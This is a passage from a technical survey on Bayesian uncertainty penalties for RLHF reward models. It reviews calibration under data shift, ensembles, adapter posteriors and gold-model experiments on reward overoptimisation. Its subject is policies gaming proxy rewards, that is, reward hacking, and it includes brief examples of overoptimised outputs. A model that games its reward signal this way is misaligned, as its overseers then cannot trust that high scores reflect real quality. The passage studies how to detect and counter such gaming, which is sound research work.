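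Some undetermined directions don't matter for choosing between answers. Parts of the embedding that depend only on the prompt, such as its subject, also cancel from every comparison, so the Hessian leaves them undetermined and they inflate the variance of every response to that prompt. Suppose the subject contributes a variance of 9, and two responses have further variances of 0.01 and 1. Their standard deviations are 3.00 and 3.16, so a penalty hardly distinguishes them, although without the shared part the standard deviations would be 0.1 and 1.0. Computing the uncertainty of each response's difference from a reference response to the same prompt, using the Hessian of differences, avoids this problem. AdvPO's final objective subtracts reference responses, averaged over prompts, which removes the shared part. But it still measures the difference with $M_D$, so in the example with the lists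 its uncertainty would remain about 95 times too small.

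## Tests on other tasks when the data shift

A restricted posterior never has more variance than the full posterior under the same curvature matrix, but that does not show whether the missing variance would have been useful. Outside reward modelling, most experiments that compare the two use image classifiers or small regression problems, and the best-known ones date from 2019 to 2022. Many test how reliable a model's confidence remains under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not, as when photographs of dogs are blurred but should still be labelled as dogs.

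Two measures recur in these tests, and lower is better for both. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so a classifier that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20. The negative log-likelihood averages $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply.

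### Sampling in a handful of directions

In 2019 Izmailov and colleagues compared three kinds of subspace, the first two centred on a trained solution. For the first, they drew random vectors from a Gaussian and scaled them to length one. For the second, they continued training at a high, constant learning rate, saved the weights after every pass through the data, and took the principal components (the main directions of variation) of the last 20 copies. Finding these components took four minutes on a laptop, compared with eight hours to train the network. For the third, they trained two networks independently, found a curve between them along which the loss stays low, and used the plane containing that curve, centred on the midpoint between the two networks. This takes about three times as much computation as training one network.

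With so few unknowns, they could sample from the posterior in the subspace without assuming that it was Gaussian. On a toy regression problem with data in three separate intervals, samples from the training-path subspace or the curve subspace gave error bars that widened away from the data. They also tried variational inference on the whole network, fitting an independent Gaussian to every weight. This missed part of the pattern in the data and gave nearly the same uncertainty everywhere except very far from the data. Inference over two well-chosen dimensions therefore worked better than inference over the whole network, although the latter used a much cruder approximation.

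On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 164-layer network reached 80.2% accuracy with random directions, no better than without them. It reached 80.5% with directions from the training path and 81.6% with the curve. The likelihoods follow the same order, but the paper lists 0.6858 for random directions in one table and for the training path in another, so the difference in likelihood between those two is doubtful. The curve's better results may come partly from ensembling, since its plane contains two independently trained networks.

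For the largest network, with 36 million weights, the comparison with full-network methods on CIFAR-100 came out as follows.

| Method | What varies | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged network, no uncertainty | Nothing | 0.668 |
| Temperature scaling | Nothing; one constant rescales the outputs | 0.613 |
| Subspace from the training path | Five directions | 0.605 |
| SWAG, a Gaussian fitted to the training path | Every weight | 0.608 |
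| Laplace with compressed curvature | Every weight | 0.769 |

The Laplace approximation over every weight did worse than using no uncertainty, and uncertainty over only five directions did as well as the better of the two full-network methods. But temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by one constant chosen on held-out data, did almost as well. The test images were also of the same kind as the training images, so a method could do well without being able to recognise unfamiliar images.

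The subspace method also needed a tuned constant. Izmailov and colleagues set the temperature of the posterior to 5,000, which makes the 50,000 training images count for as much as ten. With a temperature near 1, the method didn't improve on ordinary training. Tuning on held-out data therefore set the overall width of the posterior, and the subspace determined only its shape. Such tuning works when the held-out data resemble the data the model is later used on, but they don't for a reward model under optimisation.

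They also compared the subspace with a Bayesian last layer on six larger regression datasets. The variational version of the subspace method gave the test data a higher likelihood than the last layer did on five of them, and the last layer did worse than an ordinary network on four. On one dataset, intervals that should have contained 95% of the answers contained 83% with the last layer and about 97% with the subspace. The comparison somewhat favours the subspace, because its temperature was tuned for each dataset while the last layer kept one set of default settings.

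### Closeness to the full Laplace approximation

Faller and Martin used the KL divergence to measure how far the predictions of a subspace model lie from those of the full Laplace approximation. They tested several regression datasets and a small image classifier, where they could compute the full approximation. Their optimal subspace came close to it with a small fraction of the dimensions, in some cases under 1% of the number of weights. Because they had to build this subspace from the test inputs, the result shows only that a good small subspace exists.

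Their practical version usually came closer to the full approximation than earlier methods that select individual weights did. The exception was a regression dataset where most of the network's weights were dead, so the few remaining weights already formed a natural subset.

They then trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, and tested it on corrupted copies of the images. The table gives the calibration error with 200 dimensions.

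| Corruption | No uncertainty | 200 largest weights | 200 constructed directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.050 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Impulse noise | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.203 |

The constructed directions reduced the error in every case, by 23% to 31% under the three mild corruptions but by only 13% under impulse noise, where the network was most overconfident. This classifier was too large for a full Laplace approximation, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the remaining error of 0.203 comes from holding the other directions fixed. Most of it may come from the Laplace approximation itself.

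A result on ordinary data suggests that getting closer to the full posterior doesn't always help. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, going from 50 to 100 constructed directions raised the calibration error from 0.041 to 0.048, while the network without any uncertainty had an error of 0.040. Adding directions to a subspace can only raise its variance, and the extra variance presumably made the classifier underconfident on images that it mostly got right.

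### Some of the weights or all of them

In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) challenged the assumption that a posterior over every weight is the ideal that methods needing less computation should approximate. They prove that a wide enough network can reproduce any continuous distribution of answers with only as many random biases as it has outputs, provided that the randomness enters before the last layer. A reward model has one output, so one random bias would be enough. A network with Gaussian uncertainty only on its last layer lacks this property, because its output is always Gaussian.

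The theorem is about what a network could represent if someone knew the right distribution and set the other weights to produce it. Nobody knows the right distribution for a response unlike anything in the training data, and the theorem gives no reason to expect training to find it, so the experiments are more relevant.

One experiment used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a regression problem with about 50 data points. This sampling method is computationally demanding but approximates the true posterior much more closely than a single Gaussian does. Sampling only the first hidden layer's weights gave as much uncertainty between clusters of data as sampling every weight, and took about a seventh of the time. However, the partial sampling used a larger prior variance, multiplied by the ratio of total weights to sampled weights, to compensate for the weights held fixed.

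A harder test used standard regression datasets, each sorted by one input. Models were trained on the two ends and tested on the middle 10%. As more of the weights were sampled, starting with the largest, performance on this gap first improved and then got worse. On ordinary random splits, it improved and then levelled off. So even with a good sampler, the full posterior was not the best choice when the data shifted.

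In image classifiers, making only some layers uncertain also worked better than making every layer uncertain, but the best choice of layers differed between methods. With a Laplace approximation, uncertainty on the input and output layers slightly outperformed uncertainty on every layer, with 900 times fewer uncertain parameters. With SWAG, uncertainty on the input layer and the first block of layers outperformed uncertainty on the whole network, on both clean and corrupted images. With variational inference on CIFAR-100, making the output layer and the last block of layers uncertain gave the best (lowest) negative log-likelihood, 0.834. An ordinary network scored 0.862, compared with 0.933 when only the output layer was uncertain and 0.944 when every weight was.

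Sharma and colleagues conclude that some partly random network usually does at least as well as the fully random one. This conclusion is limited because it compares the full posterior with the best of several restricted ones. Someone who must choose which weights to make random before the data shift doesn't know which restriction will turn out best. In the variational experiment, making only the last layer random, a popular choice, did nearly as badly as using the full posterior.

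### How a fuller posterior can do worse

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that full posteriors can be much less accurate than simpler alternatives when the data shift. On clean CIFAR-10 images, averaging predictions over Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples was more than five percentage points more accurate than a single trained network, but on heavily pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single network. In another experiment, on handwritten digits with altered brightness or added fog, one version of the full posterior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90%.

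The explanation involves weights that the training data don't constrain. In the standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so the first-layer weights attached to them are always multiplied by zero and can't affect the fit. Their posterior is therefore the same as their prior, and every posterior sample contains random values for them. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them to zero. If noise at test time lights up the corners, the zero weights cancel it in the single network, but each posterior sample multiplies it by random weights and passes the result to the next layer. The same happens with any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data, and inside the network, where some neurons may output zero on every training example.

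One hidden unit is enough to show the effect. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 1 from familiar inputs and $wv$ from a new input $v$, which was always 0 in training and is now 3. The prior for the weight $w$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and every other weight is known exactly. The unit's output is $\max(0,\, 1 + 3w)$.

| Treatment of $w$ | Mean output | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted posterior that fixes $w$ at 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
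| Ensemble whose members all learned $w = 0$ | 1.00 | 0 |
| Exact posterior | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| Laplace, treating the network as linear near $w = 0$ | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The unit cuts off negative values, so the random contributions no longer cancel and the exact posterior gives a wrong mean. Izmailov and colleagues point out that models linear in their parameters mostly avoid this problem because their average prediction is the same as the single network's. The Laplace method used for reward penalties relies on such a model, taking the predicted reward from the trained weights and only the spread from the posterior.

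Their result therefore counts against averaging over a full posterior, but not in the same way against using its variance as a warning. The weights that ruin the average also produce a large standard deviation on unfamiliar input, which is what a penalty needs. The experiments measured accuracy but didn't test whether the variance was higher on the images the model got wrong.

The posterior still has a drawback, because it doesn't distinguish harmless changes, such as noise in the corner of an image, from harmful ones. A full posterior over a reward model would likewise penalise a good answer for an unfamiliar feature unrelated to its quality. With enough such features, the penalty would mostly measure novelty and hold the policy close to its starting point, much as the KL penalty already does.

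The paper's proposed remedy gives the first-layer weights a prior with covariance $\alpha S + \epsilon I$, where $S$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. The prior variance is then only $\epsilon$ along any direction in which the training inputs never varied. This made the full posterior much more accurate on shifted images, and competitive with ensembles. It works by leaving almost no uncertainty about the weights that the data didn't determine, which comes close to restricting the posterior. That improves label prediction but would remove the uncertainty needed to flag unfamiliar responses.

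It is also uncertain how well even these samplers represent the full posterior. Sharma and colleagues examined samples from the project that produced the 44% figure, which had used 512 specialised processors. Three separate runs of the sampler agreed on the label for 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but for under 60% under some corruptions. Resampling within one run gave agreement above 94% on both clean and corrupted images, so the disagreement between runs was not due to having too few samples. Each run had apparently explored a different part of the posterior, which affected predictions most on shifted data. For a network with billions of weights, researchers have only approximations of differing quality and no full posterior to compare them with.

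### Ensembles of separately trained networks

Ensembles avoid much of the difficulty with averaging because each member is a trained network that has learned to ignore inputs that never varied. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with a single network, temperature scaling, dropout (which switches off random units) and variational inference. They applied dropout and variational inference both to whole networks and to the last layer alone. The test images had 16 types of distortion at five intensities.

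Under mild distortion, the methods had similar calibration errors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under stronger distortion, ensembles had the lowest calibration errors and the highest accuracy. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but lost much of its advantage as the distortion grew. Doubling the width of a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong distortion, so size alone does not explain why ensembles did better. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, although going up to 50 still helped a little.

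The methods ranked differently on handwritten digits. Variational inference over the whole network had the worst accuracy on ordinary test images but gave much better probabilities than every other method under strong shift. Most methods remained highly confident when tested on pictures of letters, for which no answer could be right. This benchmark is early and fairly simple, but it shows that even the method that does best on distorted images may fail to detect a completely different kind of input.

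Each member of these ensembles started from its own random weights and learned its own features. The argument about unchanging inputs suggests that a fine-tuned ensemble loses some disagreement on new inputs because its members share one pretrained network. A weight that never affects the training loss gets no gradient, so it keeps its initial value unless training penalizes large weights. Members with different starting weights then disagree when a new input makes that weight matter, while members that started from the same pretrained network have the same value for it and react in the same way. With a strong penalty on large weights, neither kind of ensemble disagrees over that weight.

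### Adapters on language models

The Bayesian Adaptation Gym, the 2026 benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, provides more recent tests on language models. All of its methods, including the ten-member ensemble, train only low-rank adapters. One group of experiments trained Qwen3 models on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested them on biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics questions from the MMLU exam collection. Accuracy with a single adapter fell from 92% on OpenBookQA to an average of 68% on MMLU for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 95% to 73% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives calibration errors, with the MMLU figures averaged over the five subjects.

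| Method | 8B, OpenBookQA | 8B, MMLU | 14B, OpenBookQA | 14B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 0.056 | 0.218 | 0.046 | 0.208 |
| Single adapter with temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.126 | 0.031 | 0.109 |
| Ten adapters | 0.057 | 0.192 | 0.023 | 0.128 |
| Laplace over adapter weights | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.144 |
| Variational, over matrix $A$ | 0.033 | 0.149 | 0.025 | 0.171 |
| Variational, over a short vector between $B$ and $A$ | 0.026 | 0.141 | 0.018 | 0.128 |

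Every posterior over adapter weights was better calibrated on the new subjects than a single adapter, but the calibration error was usually still several times as large as on the original questions. The smallest posterior, over eight numbers per adapted matrix, did slightly better in all four columns than the one over all of $A$, so the number of uncertain parameters is again a poor guide to how well a posterior does.

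Laplace seems to be an exception, since its calibration error hardly rises or even falls. At 14 billion parameters, however, it was already badly calibrated before the data shifted, with an error of 0.152. Because 95% of its answers were correct, overconfidence can account for at most about 0.05 of that error, so the model must have been underconfident on questions it answered well. An underconfident method looks better calibrated once accuracy falls, whether or not it detects that the questions have changed.

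The temperature scaling results also show that average calibration on these data is a weak test of whether a posterior responds to unfamiliarity. The method applies the same constant to every question, so it cannot distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, yet it had the lowest error on MMLU for the larger model and the second lowest for the smaller.

The adapter ensemble also did worse than temperature scaling on MMLU at both sizes, whereas ensembles of separately trained networks beat it under strong distortion in the experiments by Ovadia and colleagues. One possible reason is that the adapters share a frozen network. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, and the Gym has no fully fine-tuned ensemble that would isolate the effect.

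Another of its tests changes only the form of the question. The model must work out the output of a logical circuit, shown either as a text diagram or as an equivalent formula. When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on formulas and tested on diagrams, accuracy with a single adapter fell from 84% to 61%, and calibration error rose from 0.025 to 0.266. Temperature scaling raised the error further, to 0.293, probably because fitting the temperature to the original data made the model slightly more confident. The error was 0.249 with ten adapters, and 0.214 and 0.222 with the two variational methods. The best result, 0.064, came from a method that adds as much random noise to a trained adapter as its performance on the training data allows. That method had one of the worst errors on ordinary formulas, 0.086, so it again did well partly because it was less confident everywhere.

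A third test is more relevant to a penalty because it measures uncertainty on wrong answers. Samplawski and colleagues added increasing noise to medical images and measured how evenly the model spread its probability (the entropy of its predictions) on the questions it got wrong. The model stayed confident in its mistakes with a single adapter but was much less certain with Laplace or the variational methods. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The comparison doesn't include entropy on the questions the model got right at the same noise level. If that entropy rose just as much, the uncertainty would indicate that the image was noisy but not which answers to distrust.

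On a commonsense reasoning task with training sets of 160 to about 10,000 examples, Bayesian methods for adapters had a clear advantage when data were scarce, but it disappeared as the data grew. Preference datasets are often larger than these training sets, although they can still contain very few examples of a particular kind of response.

The result on active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses which examples people should label next, is more encouraging. The Bayesian methods chose examples on which samples from the adapter posterior disagreed. All except Laplace ended up with better likelihoods than ordinary adapters, and the method with the smallest posterior did especially well. This suggests that a very restricted posterior can rank inputs usefully. However, each method also made the final predictions, so some of the gain may come from better-calibrated predictions rather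 than better choices of examples.

### From shifted data to selected responses

In all these tests, the researchers fixed the shifted data in advance and did not search for inputs that the model would get wrong. Calibration error is an average, so it can stay low despite rare errors that a search could find. Suppose one response in 1,000 gets a reward far above its true value and has the same low uncertainty as an ordinary answer. Such responses can add at most 0.001 to the calibration error, less than most of the differences between methods above. Best-of-n with 16 draws would include one about 1.6% of the time. With the 12,500 draws per prompt that Yang and colleagues used for reward models, it would almost certainly include several, and it would select one of them if it had the highest score.

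Blur and noise also differ from optimisation in that they change an image independently of the classifier's output. They often lower the classifier's confidence along with its accuracy. Optimisation moves responses towards higher predicted reward. If the objective includes an uncertainty penalty, it also moves them towards low estimated uncertainty, so even a rare kind of error that the posterior does not capture becomes more common as optimisation continues.

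## Optimising against a simulated judge

To test a reward penalty under optimisation, researchers need a true score for every response the search finds, which can mean millions. People cannot rate that many, so most experiments replace them with a second, larger reward model, a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2023.

### The gold-model design

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this setup that several later studies copy. The gold model has 7 billion weights and was trained on human comparisons. A policy with 1.4 billion weights answered each of 46,000 prompts twice, and the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. Coste and colleagues trained proxy models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion weights on these labels alone. They then optimised against the proxies and plotted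 proxy and gold scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

For best-of-n, they drew one pool of $N = 12{,}500$ answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used it for every smaller $n$ as well. With the answers sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the expected gold score for one prompt is

$$R_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} p_i\, v_i, \qquad p_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Here $v_i$ is the gold score of answer $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that it has the highest proxy score among $n$ answers drawn at random from the pool. When $n = N$, a single answer gets all the weight, so the far end of each curve, where overoptimisation is most likely to show, depends on one gold score per prompt.

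For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Their plots reach a KL divergence of 150 for PPO and 8.4 for best-of-n, but these values are on different scales. The PPO value is the average of half the squared logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. If they calculated it over whole responses, 150 corresponds to a true KL divergence of at most about 17.

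Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, looked at where a proxy goes wrong in such an experiment. They called a response supported if every token (a word or part of a word) had a nonzero probability under a model of the text in the preference data. They paired responses from the policy in training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of the pairs with supported responses, about as often as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of the pairs with unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. Many of the errors in this design thus come from unfamiliar text, which epistemic uncertainty should pick up.

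### What the gold labels leave out

The design favours Bayesian methods in one respect. The gold model supplies both the labels and the final score, so the labels never reward anything that the final score penalises. If the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy that learns to overrate them is scored as correct. The experiments can therefore test for errors from missing comparisons or missing features, but not for errors that human judges introduce into the data.

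Adding label noise doesn't change this. Coste and colleagues swapped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. The better answer in each pair still wins three times out of four, whatever its length or style, so the noise pulls the fitted difference in reward towards $\log 3$, or about 1.1, without favouring any feature. More comparisons would average out this noise, but they wouldn't average out a bias that the judges share.

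The gold model is also an imperfect measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score of such a stand-in as the true quality plus an independent error with variance $\tau^2$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the ensemble members' true errors, the errors measured against the stand-in have covariance

$$\Sigma + \tau^2\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

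where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The extra term looks exactly like a mistake that all the members share, and it leaves their disagreement unchanged. An experimenter who sees a whole ensemble overrate a response can't tell from the scores whether the ensemble or the gold model is wrong. The result assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, but proxies trained on gold labels presumably copy some of the gold model's errors, and a copied error doesn't show up in the comparison at all.

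### Averaging and penalising

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five proxy reward models. They fine-tuned all the weights of each member, starting from the same pretrained network and using the same data. The members differed only in the random initialisation of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They compared three ways of combining the five scores, which were taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance from the mean.

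Suppose four members give a response 2 and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3, so one faulty member has raised the score by a full point. The lowest score is 2. The variance is 4, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the third rule gives 1, less than any member does. Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. The variance rule keeps only the first two terms of the formula's series expansion, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For the five scores above, the full formula with $\beta = 1$ gives 2.2. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores can justify a value below the lowest score. The variance rule can give such a value, so it is sometimes more cautious than its derivation allows.

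In best-of-n with the 44-million-weight proxies, all three rules achieved final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average single proxy with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Of the three, only the mean overoptimised, and only with noisy labels. The table shows how often, with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that the optimised responses got a higher gold score than those from single proxies.

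| Proxy size | Optimisation | Mean of five | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the benefit comes from averaging, which uses no uncertainty estimate. The penalty for disagreement adds between 1.5 and 3.6 points in the table, and only 0.4 points for the 44-million-weight proxies. In reinforcement learning it adds 7 or 8 points, and with the smallest proxies the mean alone hardly helps. Because averaging alone can improve results, an ensemble may beat a single model even if its disagreement isn't useful. A Laplace approximation around one trained network gets no benefit from averaging, so any improvement must come from the uncertainty.

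Reinforcement learning was also the harder test. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. With a KL weight of 0.01, they eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward, even when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 and lost a good deal of gold reward. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict which proxies would fail. In one set of five, the proxy with the highest validation loss was not overoptimised, while others with lower losses were.

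Some sample answers show what improved. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained against a single proxy repeatedly called Seattle-Tacoma "a major hub". The variance penalty removed most of the repetition, but the new answer put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. A win rate based on gold scores reflects such a mistake only if the gold model scores the answer lower for it.

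### A posterior over one adapter

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested whether one network could supply the uncertainty. Their proxy was a Pythia model with 70 million weights, apparently the same network that Coste and colleagues describe as having 44 million after removing its output layer. They trained a rank-8 adapter on labels from the same 7-billion-weight gold model, then fitted a Laplace approximation to the adapter's weights. They also used 1,000 prompts with 12,500 answers to each.

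With the unpenalised proxy (the point estimate), the gold score began to fall at large $n$. Subtracting the Laplace uncertainty gave considerably better gold scores. The researchers tried penalty factors from 1 to 30. Penalising the variance worked about as well as penalising the standard deviation, perhaps slightly better at small $n$, and its results worsened less when the factor was very large. The penalty also lowered the proxy scores more as $n$ grew. The researchers take this as a sign that the uncertainty rises away from the training data. But any penalty that changes which response is chosen, even a random one, lowers the proxy score, so the gold scores are better evidence.

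An ensemble of adapters clearly outperformed the point estimate too, and adding Laplace to each of its $N$ members improved it further. With $\Lambda_i$ for the variance that member $i$ assigns to its own reward, the combined score is

$$\tilde r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i - \frac{k}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i \Lambda_i}$$

The formula has no term for disagreement between the members. If two members score a response 2 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula gives their mean of 4 a standard deviation of only 0.21, although each score is two points away from it. The ordinary ensemble in the comparison uses the mean with no penalty. The experiment therefore shows that Laplace uncertainty improves an ensemble that makes no use of disagreement. It does not show whether Laplace uncertainty would improve an ensemble that already has the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues, or how the two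 sources of uncertainty compare.

The experiment also doesn't include a Laplace approximation over every weight. An exact covariance matrix for 70 million weights would take about 20 petabytes, but the adapter method doesn't use an exact matrix either. Maddox, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, had already run a compressed Laplace approximation over all 36 million weights of an image classifier, so a similar approximation for a network twice that size looks feasible. It would have let the experiment compare restricted and full uncertainty on the same proxy, responses and gold scores.

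All the results for the penalty come from best-of-n. The paper's conclusion mentions a gain in reinforcement learning, but the only such run it presents did not use the penalty and produced the looping answer about companies. The difference matters because best-of-n can only select from responses the original policy writes. Afrin and Shihab show that if errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations on average, apart from an offset common to all responses to the prompt. That is 2.4 standard deviations for 16 draws and 4.3 for 12,500. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so it can produce text that would almost never appear in 12,500 draws from the original.

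### Does the estimate keep rising?

A useful uncertainty estimate should keep rising as the policy moves into text that the proxy overrates. In the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues, the variance between ensemble members rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3 when the policy optimised their mean, so the standard deviation rose by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%. The smaller rise doesn't prove that the answers were better, since the penalty rewards low variance directly.

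Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained an ordinary ensemble of five adapters on one frozen network and measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of their scores. The standard deviation rose rapidly up to a KL divergence of about 50. This made it hard to distinguish responses with high gold rewards from those of overoptimised policies, which had divergences of roughly 50 to 100.

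They suspected that the adapters were too much alike, and added a term to the training objective to keep them apart. Each adapter of rank $r$ has a matrix $A_n$ with $r$ rows. Stacking the matrices of all $N$ members gives a taller matrix $A$ with $Nr$ rows. If the members are identical, the rank of $A$ is only $r$, and if all their rows are linearly independent, it is $Nr$. Rank is hard to optimise, so they maximise a smooth substitute:

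$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert A\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The Frobenius norm $\lVert A\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Dividing the nuclear norm by it stops the term from growing just because the weights do. For two rank-1 adapters whose rows have length one, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

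With this term, the uncertainty rose gradually over the whole run. It isn't obvious why the effect is so large. The matrices start with random entries, and random rows in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. For five rank-8 adapters on a network of width 4,096, the ratio starts within 1% of its maximum. The term can therefore do little except stop training from pulling the members towards the same directions. It also acts only on $A$, not on the scores, so different weights could still produce the same mistakes.

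Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check for a last-layer method. They trained gold models with 13 billion parameters for a dialogue dataset, Anthropic HH, and a summarisation dataset, TL;DR, and used 7-billion-parameter models for the policy and the proxy. They drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, mislabelled another 30% of the pairs, and switched off the KL penalty to provoke the worst overoptimisation. Every ten steps of PPO, they recorded the gold reward, proxy reward and uncertainty for the policy's responses.

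The last-layer uncertainty generally rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened, on both datasets. Disagreement among three 3-billion-weight reward models tracked the gap less well, and on TL;DR it didn't rise steadily with the gap. Using five such models instead of three didn't help. The researchers also tested an ensemble of three 7-billion-weight models, but they included it "for completeness" because it needs far more computation. Their claim to outperform ensembles covers only those of comparable total size.

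In a last-layer method, the uncertainty estimates depend on more than the embedding. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues replace their formula with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that bases its estimates for a response on the response's similarity to training examples. They use the same embeddings and 2,000 of the training examples. On HH, the Gaussian process behaved much like the original method, but on TL;DR its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards were still close.

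Much of this correlation may only reflect how long training has lasted. Over a run, the reward gap grows with the number of steps, and so does any measure of distance from the starting policy, including the KL divergence. The uncertainty estimate could rise for the same reason. To work as a penalty, it must separate overrated responses from good ones at the same stage of training, and preferably for the same prompt. Plots of averages over a run can't show whether it does.

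### What the penalty adds to adapter ensembles

The most direct evidence for uncertainty restricted to adapters comes from an experiment in which Zhai and colleagues compared results with and without the penalty. The task was summarisation, with a 350-million-weight proxy, a 1.3-billion-weight policy and a 6-billion-weight gold model that had relabelled the data. The policy still overoptimised significantly when it optimised the mean of the diverse ensemble. Subtracting the standard deviation stopped the overoptimisation and raised the gold reward, in results from four random seeds. Both versions averaged the same kind of ensemble, so averaging can't explain the difference.

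The other comparison, in which the full method clearly beat ordinary RLHF, is harder to interpret. The ordinary version used a single fully fine-tuned reward model, so it lacked both the averaging and the penalty. In the question-answering task, the "gold" model was also smaller than the proxy (3 billion weights versus 7 billion), and the proxy had learned from human labels instead of the gold model's. A gap between their scores could mean that the proxy was wrong, or that the two models had learned different preferences from different data.

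The calibration results have the same limitation. The table gives them for held-out comparisons.

| Network | Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | One fully fine-tuned model | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Llama2-7B | Five ordinary adapters | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Llama2-7B | Five diverse adapters | 72.0% | 0.485 |
| OPT-330M | One fully fine-tuned model | 69.4% | 0.485 |
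| OPT-330M | Five ordinary adapters | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT-330M | Five diverse adapters | 69.7% | 0.481 |

On Llama2-7B, five adapters did better than one fully fine-tuned network, but the table has no result for five fully fine-tuned networks, which would be the right comparison. On the smaller OPT network, the methods barely differ.

These numbers are also too high for ordinary calibration errors. A model that gave every comparison a probability of 50% and was right 70% of the time would have an error of 0.20. Zhai and colleagues group the pairs by the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. If they keep the sign of this difference, nearly every group contains only correct predictions or only incorrect ones, and the measure improves whenever the model becomes more confident, even if it is wrong. They also rescale the scores so that the largest difference in the test set corresponds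 to 99% confidence. One extreme pair can then push the other probabilities towards 50% and the error towards 0.5, and all six values lie around there. A gain of 0.01 or 0.03 on this measure is therefore weak evidence of better calibration.

### Pessimism about the reward function

The penalties so far lower each response's score separately. AdvPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, is pessimistic about the reward function as a whole. With $\phi$ for the last-layer weights, $\hat\phi$ for their trained values and $y_{\text{ref}}$ for reference responses, the policy solves

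$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert_{M_D}\le b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

The inner minimum picks the weights, within a confidence region of size $b$, that make the policy look worst relative to the references. The reward is linear in $\phi$, so this minimum has an exact solution. If $g$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the references, the first two terms become

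$$g^\top\hat\phi - b\sqrt{g^\top M_D^{-1} g}$$

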